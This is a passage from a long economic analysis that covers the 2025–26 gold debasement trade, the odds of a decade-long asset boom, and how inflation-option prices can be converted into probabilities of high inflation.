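Most of the gain in the last row comes from interest the government never pays, and only about a quarter comes from inflation. Investors would probably see such a policy as a default, and it would badly damage the banks that had to hold the reserves. Milder versions are more plausible. Reinhart and Sbrancia point to rules introduced after 2008 that encourage banks to hold government bonds, although these rules are much weaker than a requirement to accept a zero return.

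The debt is larger now than in 2017, so the same inflation would gain the government more. But a government still needs controls as well as inflation to inflate away short-term debt. New rules that force banks or pension funds to hold low-yielding Treasury bonds, or a Fed commitment to cap long-term yields, would therefore be stronger evidence of deliberate erosion than a large deficit. Erosion can also happen without a plan, as it did in much of the 1970s, when central banks underestimated how high interest rates needed to be.

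### The debasement trade of 2025–26

Investors have been buying gold and other metals in case governments inflate away their debts, a strategy called the debasement trade. Robin Brooks, a Brookings Institution economist known for writing about the trade, thinks investors should stay in it. In *Is the Debasement Trade Over?*, Brooks (2026) traces its start to a speech on August 22, 2025, in which Jerome Powell, then the chairman of the Fed, signaled interest rate cuts while inflation was well above target and President Trump was publicly attacking the Fed.

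| Date | Event | Gold |
|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2025 | Powell signals rate cuts | Begins a steep rise |
| Earlier in 2026 | War with Iran begins and oil prices rise | Loses much of its gain |
| July 29, 2026 | Long-term bond yields jump after a Fed meeting | Starts to recover |
| August 19, 2026 | Treasury enlarges its bond buybacks | Rises sharply |
| September 2026 | Fed raises its policy rate | Keeps part of its gain |
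| November 10, 2026 | Investors expect another quarter-point rise | Falls 2.6 percent |

In a buyback, the Treasury buys its own older bonds from investors and pays for them largely with new borrowing, so its total debt hardly changes. If it buys long-term bonds and sells short-term ones, long-term yields should fall because fewer long-term bonds are available to investors. Yields were at their highest level in more than twenty years when the Treasury made its surprise buyback announcement. Brooks (2026), in *Dollar Debasement Has Begun*, reports that they then fell only slightly, while the dollar dropped to its lowest level of the year against emerging-market currencies. He compares the policy to that of Japan, where the government has kept yields down and investors have responded by selling the yen.

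The same thing happened on a smaller scale in September. *The Dollar Debasement Trap* (Brooks, 2026) reports that yields rose, the dollar fell and metals gained after the Treasury announced a larger operation than it had scheduled. The operation was for up to $6 billion, about 0.02 percent of the debt held by the public, so any effect on prices must have come mainly from what investors inferred from it.

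By the reasoning of Hilscher and colleagues, buybacks that replace long-term bonds with short-term ones reduce what the government can gain from later inflation. They also make the interest bill rise faster when the Fed raises rates, which gives the government more reason to press for low rates. The buybacks are therefore better evidence of political pressure on interest rates than of a plan to inflate away the debt.

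Meanwhile, the Fed raised interest rates in September, and by November investors expected three more quarter-point increases by the middle of 2027. Together, the four increases would more than reverse the cuts of 2025. A central bank that had lost control to the Treasury would be unlikely to raise rates this much, although three of the four increases are still only expected.

### Does gold reflect fear of government debt?

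Brooks (2026) argues in *What is the Debasement Trade?* that investors have lost patience with governments that will not reduce their deficits. He points to Britain in 2022, when the bond market fell sharply after Liz Truss proposed more deficit spending, and to Japan in January 2026, when long-term yields jumped after the prime minister promised to end "excessive" austerity. His best evidence is that the currencies of countries with low debts, such as Switzerland and Sweden, have tended to rise when gold does, which a general enthusiasm for metals would not explain. In *The Debasement Trade under Kevin Warsh*, Brooks (2026) also points out that gold kept part of its gain in September, although rising oil prices and expected rate increases should have pushed it down.

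Other explanations fit much of the same record. Gold pays no interest, so it becomes more attractive whenever investors expect lower rates, whether or not they worry about debt. Powell's speech would have lifted gold for that reason alone. The war is harder to fit into Brooks's account. Higher oil prices raise inflation, so a pure inflation hedge should have gained, but gold fell. Brooks considers oil the more important influence in the short term. He also accepts that gold now trades like a risky asset because small investors have rushed to buy it. A reader commenting on his August post pointed to central banks as another group of buyers and put their purchases at about 1,000 tonnes a year for four years, double the earlier pace.

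Brooks's theory is also hard to refute. He treats a rise in gold as a sign of fear about debt and attributes a fall to oil. He also counts the S&P 500 as a hedge against debasement, so a rise in shares would fit the theory. He predicts that gold will rise when the war ends, even if the Fed raises rates, but cheaper oil could produce the same result without any change in fears about debt. A credible plan to cut the US deficit would be a better test. If Brooks is right, gold should fall on that news even if interest rates and oil prices stay the same.

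### What a gold price can say about a probability

Suppose gold would be worth $100 if inflation returned to target and $150 if slow erosion occurred (invented figures). If investors care only about the average result and assign erosion a probability p, gold's price is 100 × (1 − p) + 150 × p. A price of $110 then implies a probability of 20 percent.

The same price can imply very different probabilities under different assumptions. If gold would be worth $200 under erosion, a price of $110 implies a probability of only 10 percent. If central bank purchases have raised gold's value in normal times to $105, and it would be worth $150 under erosion, the implied probability is 11 percent. Investors may also pay extra for insurance, which raises the implied probability, and they may be insuring against war, sanctions or default instead of inflation. Nobody can separate these influences using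 the price alone.

Changes in the price are a little more informative, especially within hours of a specific announcement. Gold rose and the dollar fell after the buyback news, which suggests that some investors became more worried about the currency. But the size of such a move is a poor measure of how much the probability changed. In the first example, a 2.6 percent fall in the price, like the one on November 10, would cut the chance of erosion from 20 to about 14 percent. A single expected quarter-point rate increase shouldn't change a ten-year forecast that much, so most of the price fall probably had other causes.

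The price of gold also isn't tied to the 4 percent threshold. Buyers might fear ten years of 3.5 percent inflation, a single jump in prices or a fall in the dollar's exchange rate, and only some of these would count as slow erosion. A forecaster who starts at 15 percent could reasonably add one or two percentage points for the reaction to the buybacks, but should not raise the forecast in proportion to the price of gold.

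## How likely a long rise in asset prices is

Loose monetary policy can raise the prices of shares and houses for years while consumer prices barely change. A forecaster has to judge how large that effect is, how long it can last and how such booms usually end.

### Why shop prices may stay still

A pension fund that sells bonds to the central bank will probably use its new deposit, which earns little, to buy other bonds or shares. Whoever sells those assets then holds the deposit and faces the same choice. The buying stops only when asset prices have risen so far, and expected returns have fallen so low, that investors are content to keep the deposits.

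Economists commonly estimate that when share prices rise, people spend about 3 cents a year of each extra dollar of wealth. In the hypothetical country with a GDP of $1,000 billion, a $300 billion rise in the value of shares would add about $9 billion to yearly spending, or 0.9 percent of GDP. If firms have idle workers and machines, they can meet that demand without raising prices much. A housing boom also affects the US consumer price index late and only in part, because the index measures rents, not house prices.

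### What a lower discount rate does to a price

The discount rate is the yearly return investors require to hold an asset. If an asset will pay cash flow C next year, that cash flow grows at a rate g forever, and the discount rate is r, its price is:

P = C / (r − g)

Suppose a share will pay $4 next year and the payment grows 3 percent a year.

| Discount rate | Price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $80 | −20% |
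| 7% | $100 | – |
| 6% | $133 | +33% |
| 5% | $200 | +100% |

If the return investors require falls from 7 to 6 percent, the price rises by a third, from $100 to $133. After that, it grows at 3 percent a year, as before. Someone who buys at $133 earns 3 percent a year in cash and 3 percent in growth, for a total of 6 percent instead of 7. The windfall goes to those who owned the asset before the price rose.

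The rise can still look like a long boom if the discount rate falls gradually. If the rate falls by 0.1 percentage points each year, the share reaches $179 after ten years, a gain of about 6 percent a year. With 2 percent inflation, the total real gain is 47 percent, just short of the 50 percent needed to meet the test for persistent asset inflation. A second decade of such gains would require another fall in the rate.

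The share price also depends on how long investors expect the lower rate to last. If they require 6 percent for ten years and 7 percent after that, the share is worth about $108 today. A decade of easy money therefore raises the price by 8 percent, compared with 33 percent if the rate fell by the same amount permanently.

### What a bubble needs

Suppose people pay $150 for the share although its cash flows are worth $100 at a 7 percent discount rate. The extra $50 produces no cash, so it has to grow by 7 percent a year to give them the return they require. If they think it has a 10 percent chance of vanishing each year, it has to grow by about 19 percent in every year that it survives.

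Low interest rates can't produce that growth alone. Buyers must also expect to resell at a higher price, often because prices have risen recently, and they frequently borrow to buy. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) agree in *Bubbles for Fama* with historians who also look for a new technology and a rush of new companies. They note that recent evidence has gone against theories in which fully rational investors sustain a bubble.

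### How much quantitative easing raised asset prices

Most measurements of how much monetary easing raises share prices are smaller than popular accounts suggest. Before 2008, Ben Bernanke and Kenneth Kuttner found that a surprise quarter-point cut in the policy rate raised US share prices by about 1 percent. Joseph Gagnon and colleagues at the New York Fed estimated that the Fed's first round of quantitative easing, about $1.7 trillion of purchases, lowered ten-year yields by 0.3 to 1 percentage point. Michael Kiley of the Federal Reserve Board estimated that when a Fed announcement lowered those yields by a full point, shares rose 6 to 9 percent before 2009, but only 1.5 to 3 percent once the policy rate was near zero. Multiplying the two sets of estimates implies that the first round raised share prices by roughly 0.5 to 3 percent, or by up to 9 percent if shares responded as they did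 before 2009.

These studies measure price changes around announcements, so they miss the effect of anything investors had already expected and any effect that builds up slowly, such as new borrowing to buy houses. Models of the whole economy give larger figures. Philip Bunn, Alice Pugh and Chris Yeates of the Bank of England estimated that looser policy had raised real house prices by 22 percent and real share prices by 25 percent by 2014. Their figures include the effect of cutting the policy rate from 5 to 0.5 percent as well as the bond purchases, and they depend on a guess about how bad the economy would have been without looser policy.

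Even a 25 percent gain is small compared with the S&P 500's roughly sevenfold rise from its low in March 2009 to the end of 2021. Part of that rise was a recovery from panic, but monetary policy would have to be several times more powerful than estimated to explain most of the rest.

### Policy, profits or a lower natural rate

The natural rate of interest is the real rate that keeps an economy fully employed with steady inflation. It can fall because people save more as they age, or because firms see fewer projects worth borrowing for. If it fell after 2009 and central banks merely followed it, asset prices would have risen without unusually easy money, and they should hold up if the natural rate stays low. If central banks were instead pushing rates below the natural rate, asset prices should fall back.

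Higher profits are the third possible explanation. Daniel Greenwald, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson attributed 44 percent of the rise in the real value of US companies from 1989 to 2017 to a shift of income toward shareholders, mostly at workers' expense. They attributed 25 percent to economic growth and 14 percent to lower interest rates. Michael Smolyansky of the Federal Reserve Board instead calculated that lower interest and tax bills produced over 40 percent of real profit growth from 1989 to 2019, and that lower rates explained the whole rise in prices relative to earnings. The results differ partly because a company that pays less interest reports higher profits, so the same gain can be attributed to either profits or interest rates. Both studies begin twenty years before quantitative easing, so neither isolates its effect.

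Share prices have risen since 2021 despite much higher interest rates, which weakens the simple claim that easy money drives the market. Ten-year US government bonds yielded about 1.5 percent at the end of 2021 and 5.02 percent on December 4, 2026, when the S&P 500 closed at 7,297, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Over that time the index rose 53 percent, or about 26 percent after inflation. If low interest rates had been the main support for share prices, a rise of 3.5 percentage points should have lowered them a lot. Higher profits, and hopes of more from artificial intelligence (AI), evidently outweighed the effect of higher rates. This doesn't show what prices would have been with lower rates.

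### Japan in the 1980s

Japan had the clearest boom of this kind. The Bank of Japan halved its discount rate from 5 percent at the start of 1986 to 2.5 percent in February 1987 and kept it there until May 1989. Consumer prices rose by an average of less than 1 percent a year from 1986 to 1989, because a stronger yen and cheap oil held down the cost of imports. With so little inflation, the Bank had no obvious reason to raise rates.

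Japanese share prices roughly tripled and urban land prices doubled within a few years, according to *Leveraged bubbles* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2015). Shares peaked in 1989 and had fallen by 60 percent by 1992. Land peaked in 1991 and then fell for almost two decades. By 2012, real estate was worth about half its 1991 value in yen. The Nikkei share index did not regain its 1989 peak until February 2024.

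The price formula suggests that low interest rates were only part of the cause. For a share price to triple with cash flows unchanged, the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate has to shrink by two thirds, from 4 percentage points to about 1.3, and stay there. The Bank's rate cut was about that large, but the full cut lasted little more than two years. Investors must also have expected much faster growth or a quick resale. Borrowing supported their purchases. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) identifies Japan in 1988 as one of the rare cases in which business and household credit overheated together.

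Japan also shows how much the choice of dates matters. The Nikkei averaged roughly 12,500 in 1985 and 17,000 in 1995, a real gain of about 20 percent. A prediction in 1985 that Japanese shares would soar would have been right for four years but failed a ten-year test like the one used here.

### What happens after a sharp run-up

Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate known for the theory that markets are efficient, objects that nobody can identify bubbles in advance. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". He argues that if the decline were predictable, shares should earn unusually low returns after rising sharply.

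Greenwood and colleagues searched US industry returns from 1926 to 2014 for run-ups, in which an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They counted a crash if prices then fell by 40 percent or more from any point in the next two years. Of the 40 run-ups they found, 21 crashed. Of the other 19, seven beat Treasury bills by at least 40 percentage points over the two years, and 12 did not.

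After a run-up, the crash rate is 53 percent, compared with 14 percent for all industries in any two-year period. The crash rate rises with the size of the run-up, both in the United States and in 31 other countries.

| Minimum rise in two years | US run-ups | US crashes | Foreign run-ups | Foreign crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
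| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

Fama was nevertheless right about average returns. After the 40 run-ups, industries returned an average of 7 percent in the first year and nothing over two years, about the same as the market, because gains in some industries offset losses in others. The 21 industries that crashed usually rose further first, gaining another 30 percent and peaking about six months after they qualified as run-ups. Computer software qualified in March 1999, rose another 59 percent over eleven months, and then fell by about 60 percent. Healthcare shares qualified in April 1978 and gained 70 percent in the next two years.

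An investor therefore could not have profited easily by selling every industry whose price had doubled, but a forecaster could have estimated the odds of a crash much more accurately. Other signs improved the estimate further. Crashes were more common when volatility was rising, when companies were issuing many new shares, when the price rise was speeding up and when younger firms' shares had risen most. Sales growth at US companies did not help distinguish the industries that crashed from those that did not.

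A search through many possible signs will find some that appear to predict returns by chance. Greenwood and colleagues corrected for this and still found at least five signs that predicted returns. But the sample is smaller than it looks, because the 21 crashes fall into about eight periods. Four crashes followed run-ups in 1928–29, and five followed run-ups in 1999–2000.

These odds also apply to single industries. The whole US market has returned more than 100 percent in two years only three times since 1925, far too few to calculate a crash rate. An industry can crash while the S&P 500 holds up, especially if other industries are cheap.

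### Credit booms and banking crises

Borrowing makes a price boom more dangerous because lenders fail along with the buyers. Greenwood and colleagues studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and counted a crisis if there was a banking panic or if bank shares fell by more than 30 percent amid widespread bank failures.

The warning signal for businesses requires that, over three years, business debt rise by at least about 9 percent of GDP (the top fifth of all cases) and real share prices rise by about 30 percent (the top third). The household signal requires household debt to rise by 7.6 percent of GDP and real house prices to rise by about 13.5 percent.

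| Signal | Crisis within three years | False alarms | Crises with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 34 of 75 (45%) | 55% | 20 of 50 |
| Household | 42 of 114 (37%) | 63% | 21 of 44 |
| Either | 61 of 170 (36%) | 64% | 32 of 50 |
| Both at once | 15 of 19 (79%) | 21% | 7 of 44 |

When neither credit nor asset prices were rising fast, the chance of a crisis within three years was about 7 percent. The signals raise that chance five- or sixfold, but more than half of them are false alarms. Waiting for both signals at once removes most of the false alarms but misses 37 of 44 crises. A looser version of the "either" signal catches 41 of 50 crises, but only a fifth of its warnings are followed by one.

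Some of the false alarms were simply early. The household signal was on in the United States every year from 2002 to 2006, and the crisis began in 2007. The signals of 2002 and 2003 count as false because they came more than three years before the crisis, but they would have been useful to someone forecasting ten years ahead.

Jordà and colleagues covered a longer period, 1870 to 2013, in 17 rich countries. They counted a bubble if real share or house prices rose well above their trend (by more than one standard deviation) and then fell by more than 15 percent within three years. Since the fall is part of the definition, every bubble in their data bursts, and the study cannot say how often a boom ends harmlessly. It does show which bursts do the most damage. After the Second World War, recessions looked like this:

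| Bubble before the recession | Recessions | With a financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 2 (8%) |
| Shares only | 37 | 7 (19%) |
| Houses only | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| Shares and houses | 18 | 11 (61%) |

Output per person was typically about 8 percent above its previous peak five years after a postwar recession began. When a housing bubble with fast credit growth came before the recession, output per person was less than 1 percent above that peak. Share bubbles made little measurable difference after the war, even with fast credit growth. A forecaster who expects a crash in shares alone should therefore be cautious about forecasting a lost decade for the economy.

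### Ten-year returns and the CAPE

The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), popularized by the economist Robert Shiller, divides the price of a stock index by its average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. The averaging keeps one bad year for profits from making shares look expensive. A simple forecast of the annual real return is 1 divided by the CAPE, so a ratio of 20 implies 5 percent a year.

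Shiller's data and the S&P 500's returns including dividends give a mixed record:

| Start (January) | CAPE | Simple forecast | Actual real return per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 24 | 4.2% | −2.3% |
| 1982 | 7 | 13.5% | 13% |
| 1997 | 28 | 3.5% | 6% |
| 2000 | 44 | 2.3% | −3.4% |
| 2010 | 21 | 4.9% | 12% |
| 2015 | 26 | 3.8% | 10% |

The ratio correctly predicted the direction of later returns in 1982 and 2000, the most extreme cases, but its forecasts in 2010 and 2015 were far too low. A 2012 study by the fund manager Vanguard found that price-earnings ratios explained about 40 percent of the variation in ten-year real returns, more than any other measure it tried. The record since 1881 contains only about fourteen separate ten-year periods on which to test such forecasts.

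The longest failure began in the early 1990s and is still going on. Since then, the ratio has been above its post-1881 average of about 17 in all but a few months in 2008–09. An investor who waited for shares to return to their average valuation would have missed most of three decades of gains. Lower interest rates, lower corporate taxes and changes in accounting rules may all have raised the normal level, but nobody knew that in 1995, and it is still unclear whether the higher level will last.

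Leger (2026), in *Shiller CAPE Ratio*, interprets today's high ratio as a sign of lower long-term returns, not of an imminent crash. The evidence supports little more than that. A high starting price should change a forecaster's probabilities for the next ten years but hardly affect those for the next six months.

### AI shares in late 2026

A model based on valuation could not explain why AI-related shares fell in late 2026 instead of a year earlier. Investors had called these shares expensive for years while they rose. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10 percent in the week to November 20, its worst week since 2020. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had just announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. To explain the fall, Croucher points to bond yields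 near 5 percent, the newly listed AI company Anthropic and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive.

Low valuations have so far been a better guide to the market's bottom, though two weeks of prices prove little. According to *Tech-Crash 2026* (2026), an article on the German site Finanzen.net, technology valuations had fallen to their pandemic level by November 20. The Nasdaq was near 22,850 then and about 6 percent higher two weeks later, even after falling 2.4 percent on December 4. Faridi (2026) wrote in *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction* that the S&P 500 had lost its gains for the year, but large investors interviewed for Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania* had not given up on AI shares.

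On December 4, ten-year yields dropped by 0.06 percentage points. With a gap of 4 points between the discount rate and growth, the price formula implies that this drop should have lifted shares by about 1.5 percent, but the S&P 500 fell by 1.5 percent. Investors must have cut their forecasts of cash flow by about 3 percent or demanded more compensation for risk. They had reason to do both, since Xinhua cites reports that revenue at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had stalled nearly 20 percent below its target.

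Debt is the part of this boom to watch. Croucher cites the European Central Bank's finding that most of the giant US cloud companies now spend more cash than they earn and increasingly borrow the difference. Forecasts put total investment by the largest technology firms at about $5.5 trillion by 2030. To set off the business warning signal, US business debt would have to grow over three years by about $2.9 trillion more than it would by keeping pace with GDP. AI borrowing could account for much of that, but probably not all of it.

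### Odds for the next ten years

Measured by yearly averages, real US share prices rose by at least half in six of the ten decades from 1926 to 2026. One of the six, 1956–66, fails the income part of the test for persistent asset inflation, and another, 1996–2006, is too close to call. The S&P 500 or its predecessor fell by at least 40 percent at some point in five of the ten decades.

High valuations make another boom less likely. The CAPE averaged more than 25 in fifteen calendar years for which the next ten years are known: 1929, 1996–2002, 2004–07 and 2014–16. Real share prices rose by half over the next decade in at most four of those cases. The table classes each case as a boom, a crash or a fade. A decade counts as a boom if it passes the test at the end, even if there was a crash on the way. It counts as a crash if it fails the test and includes a fall of at least 40 percent. All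 other decades count as fades, including those with modest real gains.

| Outcome for US shares | Decades, 1926–2026 | Starts with CAPE above 25 | Estimate, 2026–36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom continues | 4 or 5 of 10 | 3 or 4 of 15 | 30% |
| Ends in a crash | 3 or 4 of 10 | 11 or 12 of 15 | 45% |
| Fades without a crash | 2 of 10 | 0 of 15 | 25% |

The figures in the last column are judgments, and each could reasonably be ten points higher or lower. The fifteen expensive years contain only three crashes, which began in 1929, 2000 and 2007, so relying on those years overstates the risk of a crash and understates the chance of a slow decline. Interest rates could rise or fall, since the Fed is still raising them but a ten-year yield of 5 percent has much more room to fall than one of 1.5 percent.

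These odds cover only shares. House prices could pass the test even if shares did not, as happened in the decade to 2022, which adds a few percentage points. Decades that combine a boom with consumer inflation of 4 percent or more count as slow currency erosion, which subtracts a few points. The probability of persistent asset inflation is therefore roughly 25 to 30 percent. This includes booms from any cause, and the measured effects of quantitative easing suggest that easy money alone would produce only a minority of them.

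## Reading probabilities from market prices

Investors trade several contracts whose value depends directly on consumer prices, and these are a better source of inflation probabilities than the price of gold. However, the best-known market measures give only an average, so a forecaster who wants the chance of extreme inflation needs to use option prices and apply several corrections.

### What bonds and swaps give

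The US Treasury sells ordinary bonds and inflation-protected bonds called TIPS. Suppose a ten-year ordinary bond yields 5 percent and a ten-year TIPS yields 2.5 percent on top of inflation. The two bonds earn about the same if inflation averages 2.5 percent, so economists call 2.5 percent the break-even rate.

An inflation swap gives a similar number. The buyer pays a fixed rate, and the seller pays whatever inflation turns out to be. On a ten-year swap for $10 million at 2.5 percent, the buyer owes $2.8 million at the end. If inflation averages 4 percent, the seller owes $4.8 million, so the buyer gains $2 million.

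Investors who fear inflation pay extra for protection, which pushes both rates above the inflation they expect. TIPS are also harder to sell quickly than ordinary bonds, which lowers the break-even rate. Hilscher, Raviv and Reis (2025), in *How Likely Is an Inflation Disaster?*, estimate that the premium for inflation risk averages about 0.23 percentage points and cite a Cleveland Fed model's estimate of 0.39. The choice of index matters about as much. Kim and Ulate (2026), in *Are Inflation Expectations Currently Well Anchored?*, subtract 0.3 points to convert consumer price inflation to the index the Fed targets. After both adjustments, a break-even rate of 2.5 percent means expected inflation of about 2 percent on the Fed's index.

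Plante Moran's *Long-term expectations remain anchored despite recent surge in consumer inflation* (2026) reported in June that ten-year inflation expectations were close to 2.5 percent. One-year expectations had climbed from about 2.25 percent at the start of the year to around 3.4 percent by March. Investors seem to have expected the rise in inflation to be temporary.

Central banks pay most attention to the 5-year-5-year forward rate (5y5y), which is the average inflation implied by market prices for the five years that begin five years from now. If the five-year inflation swap rate is 2.9 percent and the ten-year rate is 2.5 percent, the second five years must average about 2.1 percent, because 2.9 and 2.1 average 2.5. The forward rate leaves out the effects of this year's changes in oil prices or tariffs.

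Very different risks can produce the same average. Investors who see even chances of 2 and 3 percent inflation expect 2.5 percent on average, and so do investors who see a 90 percent chance of 2 percent and a 10 percent chance of 7 percent. Only the second group sees any chance of inflation above 4 percent, but the swap rate would be the same in both cases, apart from the risk premium.

### How option prices reveal a probability

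An inflation option pays only if inflation passes a set rate, called the strike. A ten-year call option with a strike of 4 percent pays for any rise in prices beyond what 4 percent annual inflation would have produced. On a contract for $100, it pays about $14.90 if inflation averages 5 percent and nothing if it averages 3 percent. Banks and investment funds use these options to hedge their holdings of bonds and swaps.

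In 1978 Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed how to calculate the probability of each outcome from option prices at neighboring strikes. The example below uses a one-year option that pays $1 for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds the strike. It assumes that inflation is always a whole number, interest rates are zero and investors don't mind risk. The prices are invented.

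| Strike | Option price | Price minus price at next strike | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.81 | $0.50 | 50% chance of 3% or more |
| 3% | $0.31 | $0.20 | 20% chance of 4% or more |
| 4% | $0.11 | $0.08 | 8% chance of 5% or more |
| 5% | $0.03 | $0.03 | 3% chance of 6% or more |
| 6% | $0.00 | – | – |

An investor who buys the 4 percent option and sells the 5 percent option pays a net 8 cents. If inflation is 4 percent or less, neither option pays. If it is 5 percent, the first pays $1 and the second pays nothing. If it is 6 percent, the first pays $2 and the investor owes $1 on the second. The pair therefore pays $1 whenever inflation is 5 percent or more, so its price of 8 cents implies an 8 percent chance of inflation that high. The chance of exactly 4 percent inflation is the 20 percent chance of 4 percent or more minus this 8 percent, or 12 percent.

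With many strikes close together, these subtractions become derivatives. If a(k) is the price of an option with strike k and i is the interest rate until it pays, the probability of inflation above k is −eⁱ·a′(k), where a′ is the slope of the price curve. The second derivative gives the whole distribution.

Subtracting twice also magnifies errors. If a dealer quoted the 4 percent option at 12 cents instead of 11, the implied chance of exactly 4 percent inflation would drop from 12 to 10 percent. Errors matter most for the rarest outcomes, where the options cost least. Quoting the 5 percent option one cent too high would raise the implied chance of 6 percent or more from 3 to 4 percent, an increase of a third.

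### Three corrections

Hilscher and colleagues estimated the probability of an "inflation disaster", which they define as inflation averaging more than 4 percent over the 5y5y period. They found that a simple reading of option prices gives a badly wrong answer, so they corrected it for the falling value of the payout, the period the options cover and investors' dislike of risk.

The options pay in dollars, and a dollar buys less after high inflation. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that inflation will average 5 percent for ten years instead of the expected 2 percent. Consumer prices would then end up about 35 percent higher than expected, so a $1 payout would buy only what 74 cents would otherwise have bought. An investor who doesn't mind risk would pay the equivalent of 7.4 cents for an option with that payout, and someone who read the price directly as a probability would get 7.4 percent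 instead of 10 percent.

The correction multiplies the simple probability, n, by the shortfall in what the payout buys:

q(π) = n(π)·e^(π − πᵉ)

Here π is the total rise in prices over the life of the option and πᵉ is the rise investors expect, both in logarithms. In the example, π − πᵉ is 10 × 0.03, so the factor is e^0.3, or 1.35, which brings 7.4 percent back to 10 percent. The factor grows with the length of the option. For US inflation above 4 percent, its median in 2021–23 was 1.09 for five-year options and 1.24 for ten-year options. For deflation the factor is below 1, because a dollar buys more when prices fall. Simple readings therefore exaggerated the fear of deflation in 2011–12.

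The result, q, is a risk-neutral probability, and it still covers the ten years that start today. Economists can find the forward average for the last five years by subtraction, but they can't find forward probabilities that way. If inflation is 7 percent for five years and 2 percent for the next five, it averages 4.5 percent, so a ten-year option with a 4 percent strike pays out even though inflation was on target in the second half. If inflation is 2 percent for the first five years and 5.5 percent for the next five, it averages 3.75 percent and the option pays nothing, despite inflation far above target in the second half.

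Converting one probability into the other requires an estimate of how long investors think high inflation lasts. Hilscher and colleagues based theirs on the prices of options on inflation in single future years, five to ten years ahead. They sorted inflation into eight ranges, from −1 percent or less to more than 5 percent, and estimated the probabilities of moving from each range to another within a year by finding the values that best reproduced the five-year, ten-year and single-year option prices.

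The estimates imply that investors expect the United States to leave the highest inflation range within about a year of entering it. In the eurozone, they see a 69 percent chance that such inflation lasts longer than a year. The correction for the period is therefore large for the United States, with a median factor of 0.38 in 2021–23, and small for the eurozone, at 0.92 over the whole sample.

This correction is the most doubtful. It removes more than half of the US probability and depends on a belief that high inflation soon goes away, although many past inflation shocks lasted more than five years. Hilscher and colleagues measure what investors believed, and investors may have been too optimistic.

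The last correction removes the extra that investors pay for insurance. People value a payout more if it arrives when they are poor, and high inflation sometimes comes with a deep recession. If p is the actual probability of an inflation disaster, c is the chance that a collapse in output comes with it, and m is how much more a dollar is worth in such a collapse than in normal times, then:

q ≈ p × [1 + c × (m − 1)]

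Hilscher and colleagues estimated c from the records of 18 rich countries between 1875 and 2015. Output collapsed in about 36 percent of high-inflation disasters but only 8.5 percent of deflations. For high inflation, the factor that converts q into p is 0.66, which implies that m is about 2.4. For deflation the factor is 0.96, so q needs hardly any correction. With only data since 1910, the factor for high inflation is 0.62, so the choice of period makes little difference.

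### From 14.0 to 4.2 percent

The table gives the median of the monthly estimates at each stage. The figures for 2021–23 cover September 2021 to August 2023, when US inflation was highest. The full-sample medians come from slides for an earlier version of the study, Raviv, Reis and Hilscher (2024), *How Likely Is an Inflation Disaster?*.

| Probability of average inflation above 4 percent | US, 2021–23 | US, full sample | Eurozone, full sample |
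|---|---|---|---|
| Next ten years, simple reading | 14.0% | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| Next ten years, risk-neutral | 17.2% | 11.0% | 3.6% |
| 5y5y, risk-neutral | 6.3% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| 5y5y, actual | 4.2% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

Multiplying 14.0 percent by the three US factors for 2021–23 (1.24, 0.38 and 0.66) gives 4.4 percent instead of 4.2. The results differ because each number is a separate median, and the month with the median probability may not be the month with the median factor. Suppose the probabilities in three months are 10, 14 and 24 percent and the factors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The corrected probabilities are then 5.0, 5.6 and 4.8 percent, with a median of 5.0, but multiplying the median probability by the median factor gives 5.6. The gap is much larger in the eurozone, where 3.6 percent times the median factor of about 0.92 is 3.3 percent, but the median forward probability is 4.9 percent.

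The second row is the most useful for forecasting slow currency erosion, because average inflation above 4 percent over the next ten years is almost exactly how that outcome is defined. The row needs no correction for the period. Applying the risk factor of 0.66 gives an actual probability of about 11 percent at the 2021–23 median and about 7 percent at the full-sample median. These figures are approximate because Hilscher and colleagues estimated the factor from five-year disasters. The first is near the bottom of the 10 to 20 percent range that the historical record suggests, and the second is below it.

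Option prices give risk-neutral probabilities, which count an outcome more heavily if it would hurt more. That weighting suits someone deciding how much insurance to buy, and the Minneapolis Fed publishes option-based estimates because it thinks policymakers will typically find them useful. A forecaster who will be scored on what happens needs the actual probability instead.

### What the options showed after 2020

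The US probability of a 5y5y disaster was between 0 and 3 percent throughout 2020. It reached 5 percent at the end of 2021 and peaked at 10 percent in May 2022. The Fed raised its policy rate by half a point that month and by 4 points in total by December, and the probability fell to about 3 percent by the end of the year. Over the same period, the 5y5y swap rate barely moved, and policymakers had taken its stability as evidence that expectations were anchored. *The Dynamics of Long-Run Inflation Expectations* also uses inflation derivatives and highlights an elevated probability of above-target inflation after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

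Hilscher and colleagues conclude that loose policy weakened investors' confidence that inflation would stay low, and that higher rates restored it. The timing fits, but oil prices also began to fall in mid-2022. Their best response to this objection is to calculate what the probability would have been if inflation had been only 2 to 4 percent at the time. For the United States it hardly changes, which suggests that investors were judging the Fed's future behavior and not simply reacting to the latest inflation figure. The calculation relies on the same model of how long high inflation lasts, so it is not independent evidence.

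In the eurozone, the probability of a high-inflation disaster rose from 1 to 6 percent between December 2021 and June 2022. It stayed high, averaging about 8 percent over the last two years of the data, which end in October 2024. For most of the previous decade, investors there had worried more about falling prices, and the probability of long-run deflation passed 20 percent in the spring of 2020. The US probability of a high-inflation disaster was between 3 and 4 percent at the end of 2024, compared with about 1 percent for years before the pandemic.

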